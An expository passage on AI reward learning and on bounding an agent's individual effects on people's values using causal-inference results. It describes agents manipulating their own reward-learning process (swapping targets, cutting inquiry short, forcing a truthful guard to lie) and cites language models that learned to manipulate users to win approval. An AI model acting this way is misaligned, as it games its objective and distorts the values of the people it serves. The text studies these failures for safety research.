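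Unrelated results are plausible because small disturbances can change how a coin lands, and an agent that pauses to make the swap might delay the toss. Armstrong's 2018 construction, described earlier, also produces worlds with unrelated results by default.

It is also not enough for designers to consider HT and TH unlikely. Suppose their combined probability is only 1%. A target that gives half a point in HH and TT can still match the original estimates if it gives 50.5 or −49.5 points in the other two worlds, depending on who wins. The agent that swaps and loses then expects 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 50.5 = 1 point, as before. To block the construction, the prior must give both HT and TH a probability of exactly zero.

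In some cases, designers can be that confident. Armstrong and colleagues describe a variant in which both parents write down their answers before the child chooses whom to ask. The child then sees both answers, so it knows at the end which world it is in, and it follows the parent it chose. In BD, the target must therefore be Banker if it chose the mother and Doctor if it chose the father. The theorem still applies, but only if we add twelve worlds in which the child's choice changes what the parents have already written. In one, they turn out to have written BD if the child chooses the mother and BB if it chooses the father. Another world reverses this, so the child's observations keep their original probabilities. Armstrong and colleagues call these environments impossible, and a designer who knows that the choice can't change answers already written can leave them out.

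Designers can also restrict the reward functions. If every target must be W, N or a mixture of the two, only the coin that always reverses can match the original estimates. The definition in *Uninfluenceable learning agents* combines both restrictions, since it keeps the counterfactual facts fixed and requires ordinary probabilities for the original reward functions. It therefore rejects the original chess process whether the swap has no effect on the coin or the results are unrelated. But it accepts the replacement process for unrelated results if a designer lists 2W − ½ and the other new functions as the candidates. Knowing how a coin works is much easier than knowing what a person would have said in a different conversation.

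### A fixed fact can be the wrong fact

Even a process that describes the world accurately and uses only sensible reward functions can track something irrelevant. *Learning and manipulating learning* illustrates this with two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth. An AI system wants to find out whether humans prefer cake or death. It can ask a guard at random and treat the answer as correct, or first work out which guard is truthful and ask that one.

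Asking a guard at random is a proper learning process because the system discovers a fact that it did not create. If the guard says "cake", the system learns that either this guard is truthful and humans prefer cake, or this guard is a liar and humans prefer death. But if the guard is equally likely to be truthful or a liar, the answer matches what humans want only half the time, which is no better than tossing a coin.

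Looking for the truthful guard seems more sensible, and would lead to the right answer if the system carried it through. But the system can manipulate this process. If it expects an inconvenient answer, it can stop before it is certain which guard is truthful, or force the truthful guard to say something else. So this process fails the test even though it could have revealed human preferences, which the process that passes does not do.

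Whether the chess player keeps its goal therefore depends on which fact the designer uses to define the correct reward function. Suppose the designer decides that the correct reward function is the one the coin would have selected without the swap, and the swap does not affect the coin. The target is then W in HH and N in TT. An agent that swaps still knows from the coin which side it should want to win, so it gains nothing from the swap and plays to win. This rule and the one with 2W − ½ both ban individual effects on the target, but they lead to opposite behaviour.

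### One reward function for any behaviour

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their criteria assess the learning process, not the agent's reward function or behaviour. This is because we can always combine the learned reward functions into one. For each complete history, we take its score under every reward function the agent might have learned, weight each score by that function's probability, and add the results. Maximising this combined function produces the same behaviour as the original process.

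In the chess example, the combined function gives 1 point for winning if the agent has not swapped, and 1 point for losing if it has. If a designer wrote this function into the agent from the start, the agent would have nothing to learn about its reward. Its learning process would therefore be uninfluenceable whichever worlds are possible, but the agent would still swap and lose.

A riggable process can also be replaced by a fixed reward function that leads to the same behaviour. One child gave up a point to ask its mother because she would say "banker" and its father would say "doctor". A child with a single fixed reward function that gives 9 points for asking the mother and 1 for asking the father would make the same choice. We could not say that this second child sacrifices reward with certainty, because we would have to compare its choice with the alternatives under the Banker and Doctor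 reward functions separately, and it has neither.

An auditor who only watches an agent therefore cannot tell whether its learning process meets either criterion. Meeting the criteria also does not guarantee good behaviour. Williams and colleagues trained language models to win users' approval, and the models learned to manipulate users even though their reward was fixed and they could not influence it in the relevant sense. The criteria become informative once the designer has specified the candidate reward functions and what evidence should decide between them.

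### Evidence from outside the model

The theorem guarantees the same behaviour only for the observations the model includes. Suppose asking its mother lowers the child's score by 1 point under every reward function, and the child finds her diary and learns that she favours banking. The table gives the child's expected score under three learning processes that led to identical behaviour before it found the diary.

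| Learning process | Ask the mother | Ask the father |
|---|---|---|
| Follow whichever parent the child asks first | 9 | 5.5 |
| Fixed targets such as 3/2 Banker − 1/2 Doctor | 9 | 10 |
| The ghost's opinion | 4.5 | 5.5 |

The child that follows the first parent it asks now loses a point by asking the mother, even though it already knows her answer. Under the fixed targets, the diary is as informative as the mother's answer, so the child expects to value banking whichever parent it asks. In the ghost's world, the mother's diary is irrelevant because she will not be speaking for herself. Both uninfluenceable processes lead the child to ask the father and keep the point.

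Like the telephone call the child overheard in an earlier example, the diary makes the original process riggable. For this reason, *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* calls unriggable but influenceable processes "unstable". With an uninfluenceable process, new information changes the estimate by the same amount whatever the child plans to do next. This helps an agent that will keep learning, because its designers cannot list everything it might find out. But a stable target is not necessarily a good one, since the child with the target of 3/2 Banker − 1/2 Doctor is just as stable, though neither parent would recognise that reward function as their advice.

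## Can individual effects be estimated?

A ban on individual effects is of little practical use unless someone can check whether an agent complies with it. Holland's fundamental problem of causal inference makes this difficult, because we can observe the outcome for each person, like each possible world, under only one policy. A larger study does not solve this, since the outcome under the other policy is also missing for every new participant.

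Holland saw two ways around the problem. Researchers can estimate an average effect instead of an individual one, or they can fill in the missing outcome by making assumptions, such as that people respond the same way on any day and that an earlier treatment does not affect later results. Some drug trials come close to meeting these assumptions. In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, Dawid and the statistician Stephen Senn describe a trial in which each volunteer took two formulations of a drug on different days, and then took both again. Researchers compared how much of the drug reached the blood. They found no evidence that the ratio between the formulations varied from person to person, and the average ratio over all volunteers was a better guide to each volunteer's ratio than that volunteer's own results.

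A drug leaves the blood within days, but a change in values is itself a lasting trace, so repeated trials are little help there.

### Fisher's hypothesis and Neyman's

Fisher's null hypothesis is usually read as the claim that a treatment affects nobody, while Neyman's is that its average effect is zero. They require different tests because only Fisher's determines each person's missing outcome, the one they would have had under the other condition. If the treatment affects nobody, that outcome equals the observed one.

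Suppose an experimenter picks four of eight children at random to ask their mothers, and the other four ask their fathers. All four mothers say "banker" and all four fathers say "doctor". If the choice of parent made no difference to any child, as Fisher's hypothesis states, the four future bankers would have become bankers anyway, and only chance put them all in the mothers' group. There are 70 ways to pick four children out of eight, so the probability of that grouping is 1/70. The experimenter can reject Fisher's hypothesis on this evidence without assuming anything about other families. Neyman's hypothesis allows any individual effects that add up to zero, so it does not determine what each child's other parent would have said.

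As the experiment with the families showed, equal results may reveal almost nothing about individual effects. How much they reveal depends on how common the outcome is.

### The range that an experiment leaves open

Take an outcome with two values, such as whether a person ends up holding a certain belief. Let p be the probability of the belief under one policy and q its probability under another, and suppose a large experiment has measured both. Let a be the share of people who would hold the belief under either policy. Then a share p − a would hold it only under one policy and q − a only under the other, so the share of people for whom the choice of policy matters is

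(p − a) + (q − a) = p + q − 2a

The experiment does not reveal a, but it limits it. The share a cannot exceed the smaller of p and q, and at that value the result is |p − q|. It also cannot be less than zero, or less than p + q − 1, because two groups that together make up more than the whole population must overlap. At the lower limit of a, the result is p + q or 2 − p − q, whichever is smaller. Therefore

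|p − q| ≤ share changed ≤ min(p + q, 2 − p − q)

| Outcome | p | q | Smallest share changed | Largest share changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child becomes a banker | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0% | 100% |
| User holds a rare belief | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0% | 4% |
| User holds a belief that nobody holds without the assistant | 0.02 | 0 | 2% | 2% |
| Grass is healthy with and without a sprinkler | 0.9 | 0.1 | 80% | 100% |

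The experiment rules out nothing when each outcome is equally likely under both policies. It is much more informative about rare outcomes, but 4% of 100 million users is still 4 million people. In that case, the assistant would give the belief to 2 million of them and prevent the other 2 million from acquiring it.

The sprinkler example, adapted from one by Carey, shows how two causal models can predict the same result for every experiment. In one model, the sprinkler affects every lawn, with 90% healthy only with it and the other 10% healthy only without it. In the other model, 80% of lawns are healthy only with the sprinkler, 10% are healthy either way, and 10% are unhealthy either way. In both models, 90% of lawns are healthy with the sprinkler and 10% are healthy without it.

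Confirming Fisher's hypothesis requires an upper limit of zero, which occurs only when p and q are both 0 or both 1. An experiment alone can therefore prove the absence of individual effects only if the outcome never occurs or always occurs.

Proving that individual effects exist is much easier than proving that they don't. With more than two outcomes, the smallest possible share of people changed is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two probability distributions. The news assistant that drove moderates to the extremes raised the share of each extreme by 0.3 and cut the share of moderates by 0.6. At least ½ × (0.3 + 0.6 + 0.3) = 60% of its users therefore hold a different outlook because of it, although it had no effect on the average reward function. Like the divergence measure, this calculation requires only the two distributions.

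### Covariates and one-way effects

Information about people from before the experiment, which statisticians call covariates, can narrow the range. Suppose that under each policy, half of all users end up on the left, so the range is 0 to 100%. A questionnaire divides the users into two equal groups. In one group, 95% end up on the left under each policy, and in the other, 5% do. The formula gives a range of 0 to 10% for each group, and so for all users. If the assistant instead moves the two groups in opposite directions, dividing them raises the lower limit of the range. But Dawid and Senn show that the range shrinks to a single number only if, in every group, at least one policy leads everyone to the same outcome.

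Covariates should work well for stable attitudes that a person's past predicts accurately, such as loyalty to a political party, but they will work badly for values that people form during the interaction, because there is little to record beforehand.

Another helpful assumption is monotonicity, which means that the policy moves everyone it affects in the same direction. The share of people changed is then exactly |p − q|, so if there is no average effect, there are no individual effects, and the two criteria coincide. Monotonicity might be reasonable for an assistant that always promotes the same product, provided its sales talk puts nobody off. It is unreasonable for a chatbot that flatters its users, since flattery would push people with opposite opinions in opposite directions. Researchers could group these users by initial opinion and assume monotonicity within each group, but Conlon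 and Schwardmann's finding that a chatbot brought the two sides closer together shows that they could easily guess the direction wrong.

Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, propose assumptions that leave room for chance. One is that no hidden trait makes an outcome certain, so everybody's probability stays some minimum distance from 0 and 1. They tested this on census data about education and income, after deleting people's ages to create a hidden cause. The assumption narrowed the range for the share of people who would earn over $50,000 with a degree but not without one from 16.1 percentage points wide to 3.0. However, they took the minimum distance from the model that generated the data. A real researcher would not know this distance, and a wrong guess can produce a range that excludes the truth. The assumption suits political opinions,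 which probably always depend partly on chance, but researchers would still have to guess the minimum distance.

### What people's own choices reveal

*Personalized Decision Making* (Mueller and Pearl, 2022) describes a hypothetical randomised experiment in which 10% of patients die with a drug and 10% die without it. This result is possible if the drug affects nobody, but also if it saves 10% of patients and kills another 10%. A survey of people who choose freely whether to take the drug can add information that the experiment lacks.

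Now suppose that in a survey of the same population, where people chose whether to take the drug, everyone survived. The drug must affect some people, because otherwise 10% would have died whatever they chose. Suppose instead that everyone who chose the drug died and everyone who avoided it survived. Then the drug can't save anyone, because the first group died despite taking it and the second survived without it. Since it has no average effect, it can't kill anyone either. The combined data then confirm Fisher's hypothesis, which the experiment alone could not do.

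In the main example, 49% of patients survive if assigned a drug and 21% if not, and these rates are the same for men and women. In a survey, 70% of each sex chose the drug. Among men, 70% survived whether or not they chose it. Among women, 27% of those who chose the drug survived, compared with 70% of those who declined it.

If every man took the drug, 49% would survive. Men who choose the drug and survive already make up 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of all men, so no man who declines it would survive with it. If no man took the drug, 21% would survive. Men who decline it and survive already make up 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% of all men, so no man who chooses it would survive without it. The same steps give the figures for women.

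| Group | Survival with the drug | Survival without it |
|---|---|---|
| Men who choose the drug | 70% | 0% |
| Men who decline it | 0% | 70% |
| Women who choose the drug | 27% | 0% |
| Women who decline it | 100% | 70% |

The drug therefore saves 49% of men and kills 21%, while it saves 28% of women and kills none. The men's figures also violate monotonicity, which requires the survival rate in the survey to lie between the rates without and with the drug. The men's survival rate in the survey was 70%, above the upper limit of 49%.

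Mueller and Pearl chose figures that give exact answers. Usually the answer is a range, even when researchers also use what they know about the causal graph, as *Causes of Effects* (Mueller, Li and Pearl, 2021) proposes.

A study of values could randomize whether some people use an AI assistant and let others choose. The calculation would then assume that both groups come from the same population, and that an assistant affects people in the same way whether they chose it or not. Dawid and Senn doubt the first assumption even in medicine. In an arthritis study called TARGET, some centres compared a drug with naproxen and others compared it with ibuprofen, under almost the same protocol. The patients at the two sets of centres still differed at the start, and so did the results for the drug that both sets tested. The second assumption is doubtful for values, since people who choose an adviser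 probably trust it more. It would be better to ask participants which option they prefer and then assign them at random, so that their preference becomes an ordinary covariate.

### Replaying a simulated world

In a simulator, researchers can run the same world twice. They save the starting state and the random draws, let the agent follow one policy, restore everything, and let it follow another. The two runs yield R_π(u) and R_π′(u) for the same world u. The programmers must attach each random draw to a particular event, such as the mother's answer. If the program instead takes the next number from a list, an agent that takes one extra step shifts all the later draws, and the runs no longer share a world.

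The results still depend on how the programmers represent chance. The choice of parent never matters if a single random number determines both parents' answers, like the shared coin described earlier, but it matters in half of the runs if each parent has a separate number. The theorem that every unriggable process behaves like some uninfluenceable one also relies on being able to change the worlds without changing the observations.

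Replay is therefore most convincing when the whole system is software, as in the gridworld with the two parents. Researchers could also replay conversations with simulated people, such as the language models that played the users in the experiments by Williams and colleagues, but this would only show how the agent affects those language models. To check whether individual people would respond the same way, researchers would need the missing outcomes that they built the simulator to supply.

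### The dispute over harm in medicine

Doctors have to act even if they cannot narrow the range. Mueller and Pearl argue that doctors should consider how likely a treatment is to save a patient and how likely it is to kill one, not just the difference between the two. In their example, women can take the drug without hesitation, but men face a 21% chance of harm, which they call "a serious cause for concern."

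Dawid and Senn reply that following this advice leads to more deaths. Suppose a doctor treats a man only if the drug is more than three times as likely to save him as to kill him. The drug would save 49% of men and kill 21%. Since 49% is less than 3 × 21% = 63%, the doctor treats no men, and 21% survive instead of the 49% who would survive if all were treated. If the doctor knows whether each man would choose the drug, treating only those who would choose it raises survival to 70%. The doctor can arrive at this policy through an ordinary comparison of survival rates with and without the drug in each group.

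Among men who would decline the drug, it lowers survival by 70 percentage points, so a comparison of averages reveals both the harm and who suffers it. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, generalise this point. They prove that, with the same experimental and survey data, both approaches detect harm in exactly the same cases. Detecting harm, however, means proving that there is some. If survival is 50% with and without a drug in every group that researchers can distinguish, neither approach detects harm, though the drug may kill half the patients and save the other half. The theorem therefore doesn't help a designer show that an agent has no individual effects.

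Recent critics question whether preferences that depend on missing outcomes make sense. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, give an example with three tuberculosis treatments in which B is less harmful than A, C is less harmful than B, and yet C is more harmful than A. Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil give an example in which a Russian roulette player chooses between a gun that kills with probability 1/6 and one that kills with probability 1/7. Suppose the safer gun earns half a point if the player survives with it but would have died with the other, and the more dangerous gun earns a full point in the reverse case. If the two outcomes are independent, the safer gun's expected score is ½ × 6/7 × 1/6 = 3/42 and the more dangerous gun's is 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42, so the gun that is more likely to kill ranks higher under this rule.

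In *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) defend such preferences. They apply the same numbers to a judge who can release a defendant or demand bail. Bail slightly reduces the overall rate of rearrest, but causes some people to be rearrested who otherwise would not have been. A judge might reasonably give more weight to the harm that the state causes than to the harm it prevents. Koch and colleagues prove that these preferences satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice if we define them over complete cases, including what would have happened under the other decision. The contradictions appear only when we rank options by their visible outcomes alone.

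They also explain which of these preferences an experimenter can evaluate. The expected value is identifiable if the score is a sum of separate terms, one for each possible outcome. Let y₁ be 1 if a person would hold a belief with the assistant and 0 if not, and let y₀ be the same without the assistant. A score of y₁ − y₀ is a sum of this kind, and its expectation is the average effect. The loss considered earlier, of 1 for every person whose view the assistant changes, is instead

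y₁ + y₀ − 2y₁y₀

The last term multiplies the two outcomes, so no experiment can determine its expectation except when the range of possible values narrows to a single value. A designer who uses this loss has a coherent preference, but usually can't measure how well an agent satisfies it.

### Deciding without an exact figure

Watson and Beckers point out that a doctor does not need the exact probability of harm, since an upper limit can be enough. For example, if a drug raises recovery by 28 percentage points and the probability of harm is below 14%, the drug is more than three times as likely to help as to harm. They calculated the following ranges for a new set of survey data.

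| Information used | Probability of harm | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment alone | 0–21% | Undecided |
| Experiment and survey | 0–16% | Undecided |
| The same, if the drug never lowers anyone's chance of recovery | 0–11.5% | Treat |
| The same, if the drug never harms anyone | 0% | Treat |

The assumption in the third row is weaker than ordinary monotonicity because chance can still affect whether a patient recovers. Oddly, in these models a patient who has a 50% chance of recovery with or without a drug has a 25% chance of "harm", since the patient might, by chance, fail to recover with the drug and recover without it. A designer who treats chance this way will find individual effects even when an assistant changes nobody's probability of adopting any view.

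Shahn and Stensrud (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm a Doctor?*, instead use the range to limit how much a doctor's judgement could add. If treating everyone is better than treating nobody, a perfect doctor could improve on that policy only by withholding treatment from the patients it would harm. The upper limit on harm therefore also limits the improvement any doctor could make. We can use the range this way without deciding whether harm relative to a missing outcome matters morally.

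Both uses suit a designer who will tolerate a small amount of individual influence. If an upper limit shows that an assistant changes the views of at most 4% of its users, the designer can decide whether that is acceptable. A designer who strictly bans individual effects needs the upper limit to be zero.

### Scoring an action along some paths but not others

A path-specific objective raises a further problem because it combines the results of two actions in a single case. It uses the default action for the protected variable and the action under consideration for everything else. According to Farquhar and colleagues, experiments cannot identify this quantity beyond a single time step. The problem arises when the action affects a variable W that affects the reward both through the protected variable and by another path.

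Suppose a recommender must not profit from changing users' political opinions. It can show a political video or, by default, an apolitical one. Half of users then subscribe to a channel, whichever video they saw. Subscribing turns a user into a partisan. A user clicks on the next video only if they are both a subscriber and a partisan, and each click earns the recommender one point. Showing the political video also earns 0.3 points immediately.

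Here W is the subscription. The recommender must score the political video using the subscription that would follow it and the opinions that would follow the apolitical video. The user then clicks only if they would subscribe after either video.

| Who subscribes | Would subscribe after either video | Score of political video | Score of apolitical video | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same users in both cases | 1/2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Political |
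| Unrelated | 1/4 | 0.55 | 0.5 | Political |
| Different users in each case | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | Apolitical |

In all three rows, an experiment would show that half of users subscribe after each video, so it could not determine which video the objective favours.

With a single step, no variable like W comes between the action and the protected variable. Designers can measure opinions after the default action, measure how many clicks each action earns at each opinion, and combine the results. Even this assumes that the chance events that shape opinions are independent of those that shape clicks. Carey notes that path-specific effects, like counterfactual harm, require assumptions that no experiment can test. Designers may be able to calculate a range for the effect instead, and *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) proposes a framework for doing this with harm.

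The practical damage is limited. Farquhar and colleagues point out that even an inaccurate prediction of the protected variable removes the agent's incentive to control it, as long as the prediction is independent of the agent's action. The agent may then choose the wrong video, but not in order to change anyone's opinions.

### Values that nobody observes

A doctor can see whether a patient who took a drug survived, but not what would have happened without it. Researchers cannot directly observe a person's values even in what actually happens, so they have to infer them from behaviour before they can make any comparison.

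*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) treats preferences as a hidden state that changes over time. The researchers train a model on records of what earlier recommenders showed people and what those people chose. The model estimates a user's preferences from a sequence of choices and predicts how they would develop under an untried recommender. Designers can then compare this prediction with how the preferences would develop without the system's influence, and penalise the recommender for the difference. The researchers tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew.

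The method needs an assumption about how preferences lead to choices. In a common model, a person who values two articles at r₁ and r₂ chooses the first with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(r₁ − r₂)))

where β measures how consistently the person chooses what they prefer. If someone picks political articles over sports 73% of the time, β(r₁ − r₂) is about 1. If the figure later rises to 88%, the product is about 2. The person's preference for politics may have doubled in strength, or the person may have the same preference and be choosing more carefully. The choices alone fit both explanations, and only one of them is a change in values.

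The predictions also require the old records to cover the ways users would respond to a new recommender. If every earlier recommender showed mostly mild content, the records contain little evidence about what extreme content would do. Even a perfect model of this kind predicts only the distribution of preferences under each recommender, which does not show how a particular person's preferences would differ between the two.

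Mistakes in the inferred values distort individual comparisons more than averages. Suppose researchers could replay each person's life under two policies and infer the person's political side after each run, with a 10% chance of error each time. Suppose also that neither policy changes anyone's side and that half of all people are on each side. The errors balance out, so the inferred shares are still one half under both policies, and the estimated average effect is correctly zero. But if the errors are independent, the two inferred sides differ for 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of people, and the researchers would wrongly conclude that the choice of policy had changed those people's politics.
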